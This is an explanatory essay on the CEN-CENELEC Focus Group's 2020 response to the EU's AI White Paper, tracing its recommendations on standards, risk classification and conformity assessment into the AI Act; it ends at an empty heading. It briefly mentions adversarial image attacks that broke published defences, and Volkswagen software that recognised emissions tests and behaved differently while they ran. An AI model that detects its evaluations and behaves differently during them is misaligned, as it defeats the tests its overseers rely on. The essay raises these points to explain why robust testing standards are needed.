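# The CEN-CENELEC Focus Group's response to the European Commission's 2020 White Paper on Artificial Intelligence

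## What did the Commission propose in 2020, and who answered for the standards bodies?

In February 2020 the European Commission published a White Paper on artificial intelligence (AI), a consultation document that sets out policy options before any bill exists, and invited comments. That June two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, sent the Commission a response on how the European Union (EU) should regulate AI. A temporary panel of experts, the CEN-CENELEC Focus Group on Artificial Intelligence, drafted the response, which makes 34 recommendations. The Commission proposed a law, the AI Act, in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. CEN and CENELEC write standards that supply much of the technical detail under that law, and the response shows what they were asking for before it was drafted.

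### How a standard comes to count in EU law

CEN is the European Committee for Standardization, and CENELEC is its counterpart for electrical engineering. Both are private, non-profit associations based in Brussels, and neither is part of the EU. Their members are national standards organisations in 34 countries, according to CEN-CENELEC's *2019 Work Programme*. Some of these countries, such as Norway, Switzerland and Turkey, are outside the EU. A third body, ETSI, covers telecommunications.

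A European standard, or EN, is a voluntary technical document. A technical committee of delegates from the national members drafts it. The members then put the draft out for public comment in their own countries, the committee revises it, and the members vote, with large countries' votes counting for more. If the draft passes, every member must publish it unchanged as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standard. This last duty makes the system useful for a single market, since one text replaces thirty-odd national ones.

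Most such standards have no special legal standing, but some do under the approach the EU has used for product law since the 1980s, now called the New Legislative Framework. The law sets only "essential requirements", which describe a result, and standards supply the technical detail.

Under the Toy Safety Directive of 2009, for example, a toy for a two-year-old, and any part that comes off it, must be too big for the child to swallow or inhale. The directive gives no measurement, but a European standard, EN 71-1, describes a small metal cylinder 31.7 millimetres across. A toy fails if a loose part fits entirely inside the cylinder.

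The Commission first sends the standards bodies a standardisation request, a formal order to write standards for a particular law, which they may decline. If they accept, a committee writes the standard in the usual way, and the Commission checks the result against the request. If satisfied, the Commission publishes the standard's reference number in the EU's *Official Journal*. The document is then a harmonised standard, and products that follow it gain a presumption of conformity. Authorities must presume, for example, that a toy built to the standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers, unless they can show that the toy is dangerous.

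The law does not require the toymaker to follow EN 71-1, but following it is much cheaper than departing from it. A maker who applies harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements may check the toy in-house, while one who departs from them must send a sample to a notified body, an independent testing organisation that a member state has designated. The check is called a conformity assessment, whoever performs it.

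### The White Paper

The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, dated 19 February 2020, has two halves. The first, on an "ecosystem of excellence", is mostly about money and skills. The Commission wanted to attract more than €20 billion a year of AI investment to the EU over the following decade. It put 2016 investment at about €3.2 billion in Europe and €12.1 billion in North America. It listed six actions, none of which concerns standards. They include new research and testing centres, a network of universities offering master's programmes in AI, and a €100 million pilot fund for start-ups and small firms.

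The second half, section 5, describes an "ecosystem of trust". In it the Commission suggested a new law, arguing in part that existing product law fits AI badly. General safety law applied to products and not to services, and it was unclear whether it covered software sold on its own. It also covered mainly the risks present when a product first goes on sale, but an AI system may change later through updates or through learning in use. The Commission also worried that member states would take different approaches. Malta already had a voluntary certification scheme for AI, Denmark had the prototype of a data ethics seal, and an expert commission in Germany had called for five levels of regulation.

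The new law would put mandatory requirements on "high-risk" applications, which the Commission proposed to identify mainly by asking whether both the sector and the use were risky. The requirements fell under these headings:

- training data broad and representative enough to avoid dangerous or discriminatory results;
- records of how the developer built, trained and tested the system, and in some cases the data sets themselves;
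- information for users about what the system can and cannot do;
- robustness and accuracy, including resistance to attack;
- human oversight, from prior review of each decision to a stop button;
- extra rules for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places.

For everything below that level there would be, at most, a voluntary quality label.

High-risk systems would also have to pass a conformity assessment before reaching the market. The European Commission envisaged testing, inspection or certification, possibly with checks of the algorithms and of the data used in development. Where a product sector already had such a procedure, the AI checks would become part of it. Foreign suppliers would face the same rules as European ones. The Commission saw some of the difficulties. A system that keeps learning might need repeated assessments, and a duty to inform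 users is hard to verify in advance. A system that failed because of its training data might have to be retrained in the EU.

The White Paper mentions standards briefly in four of the eight parts of section 5. In part D, on the requirements, the Commission wrote that these "may be further specified through standards". In part F, on enforcement, it wrote that where no assessment procedure existed, the EU might create one with "possible input of stakeholders and European standards organisations", and that standards and online tools could make compliance easier. The label in part G would show that a product met "standardised EU-wide benchmarks". In part H, the Commission listed advice on standardisation among the possible tasks of a new European governance structure for AI.

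The White Paper never uses the terms "harmonised standard" or "presumption of conformity". In a footnote to part F, the Commission came closest by naming two possible models for the assessment. One is Decision 768/2008/EC, the template for the New Legislative Framework, which anyone who knew product law would have recognised as the basis of the route used for toys. The other is the Cybersecurity Act of 2019, under which an EU agency prepares certification schemes and the Commission adopts them. So in February 2020 standards were likely to matter to an AI law, but the Commission had not committed itself to the New Legislative Framework, the model in which they matter most.

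The White Paper also did not address how to test whether a data set is "sufficiently representative". People can agree fairly easily on what "too big to swallow" means in millimetres, but it is far less obvious what test for a data set would be equivalent to the metal cylinder.

### The consultation

The consultation ran from 19 February to 14 June 2020, according to the European Commission's results page. The Commission had first set a deadline of 19 May. An online survey covered measures to support AI in the economy and public administration, options for a future legal framework, and safety and liability.

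The Commission's final count was 1,215 replies. Citizens sent 406, companies and business associations 352, civil society 160 (mostly non-governmental organisations, with some trade unions and consumer groups), academic and research institutions 152, public authorities 73, and others 72. Digital Watch's *European Commission publishes findings from public consultation on AI* gives a total of over 1,200, while *Public consultation results on the White Paper on AI* (2020), from the electronics industry association AENEAS, gives over 1,250. AENEAS says its total includes position papers, so the higher figure probably counts some that people sent in without filling out the survey.

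The first topic caused little dispute, and 90% of respondents rated action on skills as important. Respondents were more divided on the legal questions. Wahl (2020) reported in *Commission: Interim Report on Consultation of AI White Paper* that 42.5% agreed that new compulsory rules should apply only to high-risk AI, while 30.6% were sceptical of that limit. On liability, 60.7% favoured revising the Product Liability Directive, the EU law that makes producers pay for damage from defective goods. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021), which accompanied the proposal for the AI Act, described respondents as "largely supportive of regulatory intervention". That seems a fair summary of the responses, although respondents were self-selected and some of the NGO answers were coordinated.

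A study that the Commission ordered from the think tank CEPS and two consultancies gives the detail behind the percentages. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) reviewed 408 position papers and 6,667 free-text answers. Their overview records at most three main arguments from each paper, so its counts of papers making each argument are minimums. The most common complaint, in at least 74 papers, was that the definition of "high-risk" was unclear or needed improvement. At least 52 papers discussed the voluntary label; at least 21 were sceptical and only eight explicitly supported it. More than half of the papers (54%) did not mention the mandatory requirements, while at least 23% broadly agreed with the Commission on them and at least 12% broadly disagreed.

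Standards drew little comment. The closest category in Renda and colleagues' summary is 20 respondents who, when asked what else the Commission should do, stressed a global approach and international cooperation or standards. Conformity assessment drew more comment, and respondents disagreed about it. In one open question, 32 respondents, including carmakers and NGOs, wanted independent outside assessors, while 29 asked the Commission to avoid burdensome procedures. The US Chamber of Commerce predicted a "significant bottleneck", with small firms either avoiding high-risk fields or taking their products abroad.

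The same study has some evidence on whether that fear was reasonable. Renda and colleagues estimated that an outside examination of a hypothetical AI system costing €170,000 to develop would cost €16,800 to €23,000, or roughly 10 to 14% of the development cost. They added that suitably qualified notified bodies were extremely scarce, and that these bodies struggled to quote a price because nobody had yet clearly defined the requirements and testing procedures. For toys, the standard EN 71-1 defines these. The standards bodies could therefore point to a real gap, which few other respondents raised.

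### The Focus Group and its paper

CEN and CENELEC already had a Focus Group working on the subject. *AI and Cybersecurity* (Bezombes, 2021), a slide presentation by the group's co-chair, Patrick Bezombes, dates the group's launch to 2019. A later European Commission plan for standards in information technology gives December 2018. Perhaps one date marks the decision to form the group and the other the start of its work.

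The Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC, which steer each body's standards work, instructed the group to produce a road map of the AI standards Europe needed. The group had more than 70 experts by June 2020 and delivered the road map that September. A focus group of this kind advises and cannot write or adopt standards.

National standards bodies supplied delegations to the Focus Group. The Dutch body, NEN, for example, set up its own AI committee in February 2019, which became the Dutch member of the group, according to *Focusgroep werkt aan Europese standaarden voor AI en big data*, a report in the Dutch healthcare publication Skipr. NEN said it took part because the Netherlands was using more and more AI without any legal framework, which left people with worries that standards might help to settle.

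The Focus Group had expertise that most of the other respondents lacked, especially in how to turn a legal requirement into something a laboratory can test. It also spoke for organisations with a stake in the Commission's decision. If the Commission chose the toy model for AI, it would send the requests for standards to CEN and CENELEC, and their national members, many of which earn part of their income by selling standards, would have a large new field. This interest doesn't make the Focus Group's advice wrong, but it does mean that the group's recommendation of a greater role for standards is weak evidence in itself, and has to be judged on the reasons given for it.

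The short document, titled *CEN-CENELEC response to the EC White Paper on AI*, came out in June 2020, about three months before the Road Map. The Focus Group sorted its 34 recommendations under 12 themes and added comments on two other papers that the Commission had published on the same day as the White Paper. The largest theme is risks and values, with eight recommendations, though one might expect standards bodies to focus on testing or certification. CEN-CENELEC's *CEN and CENELEC launched a new Joint TC on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) traces the permanent AI committee, JTC 21, partly to the response.

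## What did the Focus Group want changed in the planned AI law?

Recommendations 5.1 to 8.2 of the response mostly concern what the law should regulate, how it should define AI, which systems it should call high-risk, how it should weigh risks and values, and whether it should offer a voluntary label. The objection in 6.1, on scope, has the widest consequences, because if the Commission had accepted it, it would have written a law that was not an AI Act.

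### Should the law single out AI?

The European Commission argued for new rules partly because of problems it associated with AI. It said that AI products can change after sale through updates or learning, that their opacity can make breaches of the law hard to prove, and that responsibility may be unclear when one company adds AI to another's finished product. The Focus Group replied that conventional software has all of these problems too. It wanted the law to regulate how an application behaves, regardless of the technique used.

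The White Paper partly supports this. The Commission conceded that some of the risks "are not limited to products and services that rely on AI", though it added that AI may make them worse. It also gave the example of a children's smartwatch, which need not contain any AI. The Commission said that safety authorities struggle to act against such a product, even when its security is so weak that a stranger could use it to reach the child.

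Two banks could turn down the same loan applicants for the same bad reason, one using a model trained on past loans and the other using a points table written by an employee. A rule about behaviour would treat both banks the same way, but a law about AI would apply only to the bank with the trained model.

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), which accompanied the bill, compared five options, ranging from a voluntary label to mandatory rules for all AI. None matched the group's idea of a law for all software based on its behaviour, so the Commission never directly tested that idea. The closest option was to regulate AI sector by sector. The Commission objected that different laws might define AI differently, that a single system could fall under several of them, and that the authorities enforcing them would have no common forum. It listed 19 existing product laws that might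 need revision. Uses such as recruitment software, where the main danger is to people's rights, would each have needed a new law or a change to another existing law.

These are good reasons not to regulate sector by sector, but weak reasons to reject a single law that applies whatever technique a system uses. A better argument for an AI-specific law is that trained models need different checks. An inspector can find the unfair line in a points table by reading it, but usually has to test a trained model on data and examine its training data. That justifies special rules on training data, but is a weaker justification for the Act's rules on record-keeping and human oversight, which would be just as useful for the points table.

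The EU adopted an AI-specific law and dealt with some problems of ordinary software in other laws. The 2024 Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including defects that arise from updates, and the Cyber Resilience Act of the same year sets security requirements for products with digital components.

In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act and gave more weight to product law. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Commission may limit particular AI Act duties for products whose own safety law already protects people equally well. The change was larger for machinery. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, a guide to the amendments, describes a move to a "sectoral approach", in which AI requirements reach machines mainly through the machinery regulation. Disagreement over this delayed the deal, which negotiators had expected in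 late April, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. But these changes mainly reduce duplication. AI in a machine still gets special treatment because it is AI, which the Focus Group had objected to.

### What counts as AI?

The White Paper describes AI as "a collection of technologies that combine data, algorithms and computing power", and its section on regulation names data and algorithms as the main elements. The Focus Group objected in recommendations 5.1 and 5.2 that such wording could cover almost any software. It would indeed cover a payroll program, which applies an algorithm to data on a computer. The White Paper also quotes two narrower definitions in footnotes, so it was unclear which definition a future law would use.

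Businesses tended to agree with the group that the definition was too broad. The European Commission counted at least 11% of large companies and 10% of small and medium-sized ones that held this view. Civil society organisations tended to find the definition too narrow.

The group preferred terms from ISO and IEC, the international counterparts of CEN and CENELEC. The vocabulary standard from their joint AI committee, SC 42, was still a draft in June 2020 and came out in 2022 as ISO/IEC 22989. It defines an AI system as an engineered system that produces outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. Read literally, this also covers the payroll program. Notes to the definition mention AI techniques, but readers need to know already what those are.

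The Commission instead started from a 2019 definition by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, because it was technology-neutral and accepted by the EU's trading partners. The 2021 bill added a list of techniques that included "statistical approaches", which was open to the same complaint. Lawmakers later dropped the list. Article 3(1) of the Act now covers a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The system's objectives may be explicit or implicit, whereas the ISO/IEC wording suggests that humans must have spelled them out.

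The verb "infers" does the most to narrow the definition. A recital, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes systems that only execute rules written by people, so the definition doesn't cover the payroll program. The Act therefore addresses the group's complaint better than the vocabulary the group favoured. The boundary is still unclear. CEPS's *Analysis of EU AI Office stakeholder consultations* (2025) records that the Commission's AI Office, which helps to enforce the Act, consulted stakeholders on where it lies. In February 2025 the Commission issued guidelines that exclude, among other things, basic data processing and some simple prediction methods.

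### Which systems are high-risk?

Under the White Paper an application would be high-risk if it met two criteria together:

- the sector is one where significant risks are likely, such as healthcare, transport, energy or parts of the public sector, and the law would list these sectors exhaustively;
- the particular use within that sector is also likely to create significant risks.

The European Commission allowed for exceptions. AI would always count as high-risk when used for recruitment, for decisions affecting workers' rights, or for remote biometric identification and other intrusive surveillance. The Commission was also considering adding some uses that affect consumers.

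The Commission gave the example of a hospital's appointment system to show why the test needed a second criterion. It reasoned that healthcare is a risky sector, but that a flaw in scheduling would normally not be serious enough to justify legislation. In recommendation 6.2, however, the Focus Group pointed out that such a system could discriminate between patients.

Clinics lose money when patients miss appointments, so scheduling software might predict who will not turn up and double-book their slots. If poorer patients have missed more appointments in the past, perhaps because they can't easily leave work, the software will double-book them more often and they will wait longer. This can happen even when its predictions are accurate. The group was concerned about this kind of harm from a system that works as designed, whereas the Commission seems to have been thinking of malfunctions.

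The appointment system meets the sector criterion but not the use criterion, so the Commission's mistake, if it is one, lies in its judgement about use. Removing sectors from the test would not fix that. The White Paper also suggested that uses with "legal or similarly significant effects" on a person's rights could count as risky, which might have supported classing the system as risky.

More respondents to the consultation supported limiting new compulsory rules to high-risk AI than doubted the idea. According to the European Commission's later breakdown by group, small and medium-sized companies favoured the limit by 51% to 21%, while more civil society organisations opposed it than supported it. The Scottish Government's response, *European Commission white paper on artificial intelligence*, questioned whether the law needed a two-way split. It called risk "a continuum" and suggested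 that the requirements could apply to any AI, with their strictness depending on the level of risk.

The Commission kept the split but dropped the broad sectors, which the European Parliament wanted to keep. It explained that document management in the courts may be harmless, while a use in a supposedly safe sector may be dangerous. To find the risky uses, officials started from 132 examples in a draft ISO/IEC report, so SC 42's work did feed into the bill at this point. They assessed uses by factors such as how severe and reversible the harm might be, and whether people could opt out.

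Article 6 of the Act classes AI as high-risk in two cases. The first is AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if that product needs an outside conformity assessment. The second is AI with a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, essential services and law enforcement. Sectors still play a limited role, because the Commission may add new uses only within these areas. A provider can argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it does a narrow procedural task, but not if the system profiles people.

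The hospital scheduler would probably still fall outside the high-risk category. Booking software is not normally a medical device. Annex III does cover systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare, and systems that triage emergency patients, but an ordinary scheduler decides when a patient is seen and rarely decides whether they are seen at all. EU law against racial discrimination applies to healthcare in any case, but a patient would have to notice the pattern of discrimination before they could use that law.

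The 2026 amendments help a little. Checking a scheduler for ethnic bias may require data on patients' ethnicity, which EU data protection law heavily restricts. The original Act made a narrow exception for providers of high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council extended it, under strict safeguards, to providers and users of other AI systems. A hospital may now be able to run the check, though the change does not require it to.

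The high-risk category has become narrower for products. AI now counts as a safety component only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Software that only adds convenience or makes a service more efficient does not count. The Act required guidelines on the classification by February 2026, but the Commission was still consulting on a draft in July, as BSA's *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026) shows. The high-risk duties are not yet in force. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, another guide to the amendments, gives the delay as 16 months for the uses in Annex III, to December 2027, and 12 months for AI in regulated products, to August 2028.

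### The risk of not using AI

In recommendations 7.1 to 7.7, on values and rights, the group asked the Commission to consider the risk of not using AI as well as the risk of using it. For example, if an AI scanner finds tumours that doctors miss, keeping it out of hospitals also harms patients.

The White Paper praises the benefits of AI at length, but its high-risk test counts only harms. The European Commission acknowledged that human decisions can be biased too, and argued that the same bias in AI could affect many more people. That is a reason for caution about scale, but it doesn't address what a regulator should do when the AI is less biased than the people it would replace.

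In 2021 the European Commission argued for regulation on the grounds that not using AI can do harm. It wrote that hospitals had been slow to adopt CT scans for diagnosing COVID because they were reluctant to use uncertified technology. On this view, mandatory checks would increase the use of AI because buyers would trust it. Checks could plausibly both encourage and discourage use, and a single example can't show which effect is larger.

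Article 7 of the final Act requires the Commission to consider the size and likelihood of a system's benefits when adding uses to the high-risk list. The ten factors that the Commission proposed in 2021 did not include benefits. Article 46 lets national authorities authorise a high-risk system before its assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as protecting life and health. Both provisions fit the group's advice, although the *Impact Assessment* does not connect them to it.

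In 2021 the Commission rejected a separate assessment of a system's effects on fundamental rights, arguing that data protection law already required something similar. Lawmakers nevertheless added Article 27 to the Act, which requires such an assessment from public bodies and some private users of high-risk systems.

The Act also bans some practices, and the 2026 amendments added AI that generates child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. A ban leaves little room for weighing benefits case by case, so the European Parliament and Council stated that this one does not prevent some medical uses of intimate images, or tests in which experts try to make a system produce abuse material to check its safeguards.

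### The voluntary label

Companies could earn the White Paper's voluntary label by accepting either the high-risk requirements or a similar set written for the label. Those requirements would then be binding, and authorities would enforce them.

In recommendations 8.1 and 8.2, the Focus Group called the label premature because the standards it would depend on did not exist. If nobody has agreed how to measure robustness, for example, two companies could display the same label after doing different tests.

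The label had more support in the survey than in the position papers, where sceptics outnumbered supporters. The European Commission reported that 50.5% of survey respondents found it useful or very useful and 34% did not. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, also asked for a label in June 2020, the same month as the Focus Group's response.

The Commission still dropped the label from its preferred option. It thought that a label might be too complex and costly for small companies, and that buyers might confuse it with the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements. It also expected that writing standards for so many kinds of low-risk AI would be "very complex and lengthy". The group had a similar concern, but it objected to the timing, while the Commission doubted whether the work was feasible at all.

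The Act has voluntary codes of conduct instead of a label. Under Article 95, the AI Office and the member states encourage companies to apply some or all of the high-risk requirements to systems that are not high-risk. Companies or their associations may write the codes, which can also cover matters such as environmental impact and accessibility. The codes can start without standards, but buyers learn much less from them than they would from a label, because the codes have no common mark and the Commission does not have to approve them.

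### "General or super AI"

The group also approved of the White Paper's focus on narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, and its omission of "general or super AI". This made sense for a product law at the time. The White Paper's test and the later Act both classify a system largely by its intended use, and speculation about machines that surpass humans would not have helped anyone write requirements for a product such as a scanner.

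Models that fitted neither description caused the difficulty. At the end of May 2020, OpenAI had published its paper on GPT-3, a language model that could attempt many tasks it had not been specifically trained for. Such a model has no single intended use, so it is hard to classify under a law organised around uses. The Commission's 2021 bill had no separate rules for these models. The Council began to add some during the negotiations, and after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the Parliament proposed duties for the models behind such products. The two institutions agreed on a separate chapter for these models in December 2023.

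That chapter has applied since August 2025. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, publish a summary of the training content and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Among other duties, providers of the most capable models must also test for serious risks and report incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. This threshold applies regardless of how the model will be used, and so departs from the Focus Group's recommendation in 6.1 to regulate applications.

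## What role did the Focus Group want standards to play?

The Focus Group wanted standards to supply common methods for managing risk, evidence for courts, and ways of testing systems and checking how companies build them. Only some of these uses would have given a standard much legal force. The group also warned that much of the research needed for such standards had not yet been done.

### Risk, liability and testing

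The group wanted common methods of risk management (recommendation 6.3). Existing standards define risk differently. ISO 31000, the general guide to risk management, defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the objectives are normally those of the organisation using the guide. ISO 14971, for medical devices, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Suppose two companies sell software that ranks job applicants. The first could treat unfair rejections mainly as a risk of lawsuits and bad press, while the second estimates how many good applicants the software rejects and how much this harms them. Both companies would have a risk assessment, but an authority could not compare the two.

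Section 6 of the response also connects standards with liability. A company that followed a recognised standard could use this as evidence that it had met its duty of care, the care that the law expects of a reasonable business. If a delivery robot knocks over a pedestrian who then sues for negligence, the court has to decide what a careful operator would have done, and it can compare the company's conduct with a published standard.

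This is separate from the presumption of conformity, which concerns safety authorities rather than victims. It would also have helped companies less than it seems, because the Product Liability Directive then in force made producers pay for damage from defective products however careful they had been. Producers had a defence if mandatory public rules had caused the defect, but not if a voluntary standard had. Evidence of care therefore mattered mainly in claims under national negligence law.

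Recommendation 11.2 concerns virtual testing, or running a system in a simulation. Roughly one person dies for every 100 million miles driven on American roads. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car's death rate is no higher, its maker would have to drive it about 300 million miles without a death, and might have to start again after a major software update. A simulator can cover that distance cheaply, but the result means little unless the simulated pedestrians behave like real ones. A standard could describe how to check that they do, and which situations every simulation must include.

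In 12.2 the group wanted conformity assessment to be specific to each sector. For example, the organisations that already assess medical devices would also check the AI in software that reads heart scans. The White Paper had proposed much the same where a procedure already existed. DIGITALEUROPE (2020), a Brussels association of digital technology companies, agreed, and opposed a "new stand-alone horizontal process for AI". The approach works less well for recruitment software, which has no existing procedure. The common risk methods in 6.3 would probably be most useful there, because the sector has no established practice.

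### Standards for running an organisation

The group linked standards to legal compliance most clearly in recommendation 7.8. It named standards on risk and impact assessment, data management, test documentation and human oversight, and wrote that these should count as measures "to ensure and to document regulatory conformance". The standards would guide a company's work and give it evidence of compliance to show an authority.

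Three of the four subjects match headings in the White Paper's list of requirements. The fourth, risk and impact assessment, has no heading there, though a company would use it to find out how much of the other three it needs. All four describe how an organisation works, and none sets a level of accuracy or robustness that a system must reach.

If a bank used AI to decide on loans, an inspector could use standards like these to request the bank's analysis of who might suffer from wrong decisions, its records of where the training data came from, its test reports, and the names of the staff who can overrule the model. The bank would know in advance what to keep. But neither could use the standards to judge whether the model's error rate is acceptable.

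A standard of this type is called a management system standard. It covers matters such as responsibilities, internal audits and the correction of mistakes, and an outside auditor can certify that a company meets it. The best-known examples are ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. In 2020 the international committee SC 42 was working on one for AI, which ISO and IEC later published as ISO/IEC 42001. The Focus Group turned 7.8 into a more definite plan in its Road Map that September, calling on CEN and CENELEC to follow SC 42's project and consider adopting the result in Europe.

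Certifying the process is practical even when an AI model changes often. If a company retrains its fraud detection model every week, it isn't practical for an outside body to examine 52 versions a year, but it can check that the company tests each version properly before using it. DIGITALEUROPE made this argument for a voluntary certificate covering a company's processes, and pointed to SC 42's work on management systems. It went further than the Focus Group did in 7.8 by presenting good internal governance as an alternative to assessment before sale. The group presented standards as a way for companies to meet legal requirements and show that they have met them.

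The disadvantage is that a company can meet a process standard such as ISO 9001 while consistently making a bad product. EU law on medical devices deals with this by requiring the manufacturer both to have a quality management system, for which it can follow the standard EN ISO 13485, and to show separately that the device is safe and works. Recommendation 7.8 is reasonable if process standards for AI are similarly used alongside tests of the system itself, rather than in place of them.

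### The missing request

The Focus Group mentions presumption of conformity only in section 2 of its response, which is explanatory. None of its 34 recommendations is an explicit request for a law based on it. Recommendation 7.8 comes closest, but a measure that "documents" conformance could be only one piece of evidence among others, which is much weaker than a presumption.

Other respondents were more explicit. DIGITALEUROPE wanted standards to have a central role in supporting conformity assessment, and cited the presumption of conformity under the New Legislative Framework as an example. Nigel Cory's *Response to the Public Consultation for the European Commission’s White Paper* (2020), written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, assumed that the Commission's plan rested on that framework and objected to the plan partly for that reason.

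If an American critic read the White Paper this way, the standards bodies very likely did too, and they may have seen no need to ask for something they expected to get. This is a guess. The response shows that the group explained the mechanism to the Commission, but it is weak evidence that the group proposed it.

### Research before standards

In recommendations 10.1 to 10.3 and 13.1 to 13.3, the group asked for funding and warned that standards need prior research. A standard usually records a method that experts already know to work, and for many properties of AI systems, no such method existed in 2020.

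Resistance to attack is a good example. Researchers had known for years that changes to an image too small for a person to see can make a model misidentify it. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine new defences that a leading machine learning conference had just accepted. They broke six completely and one partially. If a committee had written any of those seven into a standard, it would have been certifying insecure systems as secure.

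Other terms in the White Paper needed a different kind of work. In *Response to the European Commission’s consultation on AI*, Belfield, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2020), academics at Cambridge, Valencia and Copenhagen, examined its demand for "reproducible outcomes". They pointed out that most AI systems are not deterministic, so the same input may not produce the same output twice. Somebody would have to decide whether each result must be repeatable or only the general pattern, and which statistical measure to use. They also wanted clear benchmarks for "sufficiently representative" data, but did not say that standards bodies should write them.

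Funding also affects who writes the standards. Committees do not normally pay their experts, so employers cover the cost of their time, which large technology companies can afford more easily than universities or charities.

The group's warning is convincing partly because standards bodies were admitting to the Commission that they could not yet supply much of what a law would need. The warning also implied that a law relying on new standards would have to wait for research, then committee work, and then a vote.

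### International or European standards?

In recommendations 9.1, 9.2, 14.1 and 14.2, the group wanted Europe to build on the work of ISO and IEC while protecting European values and sovereignty.

The practical case for international standards was strong. SC 42 had held its first meeting in 2018, while CEN and CENELEC had no permanent AI committee. Europe's limited number of experts could not easily write both European and international standards, and companies selling both in Europe and abroad would rather pass one test than two. DIGITALEUROPE wanted the EU to help coordinate international work for similar reasons, including easier access to foreign markets for European companies.

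The case for separate European standards is easiest to see where a technical choice depends on values. Suppose a tax office uses AI to pick out returns for investigation. It has 100 returns from self-employed people, 50 of which contain errors, and 100 from employees, 20 of which contain errors. The software gives these results:

| | Self-employed | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| Returns with errors | 50 | 20 |
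| Returns flagged | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged returns that do have errors | 40 | 16 |
| Correct returns flagged by mistake | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

In both groups, the software finds 80% of the errors, and 80% of the returns it flags do have errors. Yet a self-employed person with a correct return is four times as likely to face an investigation. Better programming could not remove this problem, because when the underlying rates differ between groups, an imperfect system can't in general make all three of these measures equal. Anyone who sets a pass mark in a standard on bias therefore has to choose between them, and can't make that choice on research alone. European lawmakers might choose differently from an international committee. It is also open to question whether a European committee of technical experts should make that choice.

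Sovereignty is more about who controls the process. The American standards body, ANSI, runs SC 42's secretariat. Every participating country has one vote, so European countries can outvote the United States or China when they agree. But votes come late, and much depends on the experts who write the drafts, and most of the largest AI companies at the time were American or Chinese. The Commission can also send a standardisation request to CEN and CENELEC, but not to ISO or IEC.

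The group's Road Map proposed adopting international standards where they fit, writing European ones where they do not, and setting up a permanent joint committee for the work. There was a precedent in medical devices, where EN ISO 13485 adds European annexes to an international standard. The annexes show how the standard's clauses correspond to the requirements of EU law and where they fall short.

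CEN and CENELEC created the committee, JTC 21, in 2021, with Danish Standards as its secretariat. Its official scope, reproduced in iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*, says that it must consider adopting standards from SC 42 and others, and that its own work must "underpin primarily EU legislation, policies, principles, and values". CEN-CENELEC's *Business Plan for JTC 21* (2022) puts international work first and describes the committee as a way of supporting SC 42.

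In his 2021 slides, the Focus Group's co-chair, Bezombes, also predicted that most of SC 42's international standards would become the basis of European ones. He listed safety, ethics and sovereignty as possible subjects for separate European work, and added security with a question mark.

The Road Map's rule is sensible, but it left open the hardest question, which was whether a given standard would fit the law. Nobody could judge that in September 2020, because the Commission had not yet proposed the law. A management system standard that helps a company pursue its own objectives might not suit a law meant to protect other people from that company. JTC 21 later wrote a separate standard, EN 18286, for the AI Act's rules on quality management.

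### Should anyone check AI before it is sold?

Cory doubted that assessment before sale suited AI at all. He questioned whether the EU could use the same legal system and testing infrastructure for AI as for "physical goods, like toys", and thought the Commission was acting before experts had agreed on what would work. Eline Chivot of the Center for Data Innovation, which is affiliated with ITIF, took a similar view in *Response to the European Commission's Consultation on the White Paper* (2020), calling the proposed controls "onerous and counterproductive".

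Much of Cory's argument was about trade. He wrote that the EU's system favours standards from its own recognised bodies and leaves a "secondary, more limited and onerous lane" for companies that use others. It also requires notified bodies to be in the EU. He expected that fewer foreign companies would enter the market and that those that did would export less. Other countries might then copy the system and use it against European companies, perhaps by demanding their source code.

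Part of Cory's criticism can be answered, because CEN and CENELEC can adopt international standards, as the Focus Group wanted, and the White Paper allowed for testing bodies outside the EU under mutual recognition agreements. His point about capacity is harder to dismiss, and later events supported it. The EU had recently tightened its rules on medical devices, and ITIF described a shortage of both standards and testing bodies. In 2023 the EU gave manufacturers of many existing devices until 2027 or 2028 to comply, largely because notified bodies could not process the applications in time.

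DIGITALEUROPE would have kept some assessment before sale, with companies doing most of it themselves. It wanted new AI checks only where there was a serious risk of significant harm to health and safety, a limit that would probably exclude recruitment software.

Belfield and colleagues wanted the opposite. Their main recommendation was to keep the Commission's plan for independent testing centres and "not water it down". They argued that small companies would struggle to build their own assessment systems, and that developers are often not experts in the harm their products can do. They cited Volkswagen, Boeing, Google and Amazon as examples of failed self-assessment, and said such companies should not be "marking their own homework".

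Boeing is a good example, since the American aviation regulator had let the company's own staff do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Volkswagen is a weaker example, because its diesel cars had to pass official laboratory tests in Europe with outside testers involved. They passed because their software recognised the test and reduced emissions while it ran. Independent testing doesn't help much if the product can detect the test. This is a problem for standards too, because manufacturers can prepare for a published test.

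The Focus Group's position was less definite than any of these. Some sectors require an outside body to assess products and others let the manufacturer do it, so sector-specific assessment under 12.2 would leave that choice to each sector. Standards would be useful either way, since an independent laboratory and a company testing its own product both need to know what to measure.

### What the standards bodies stood to gain

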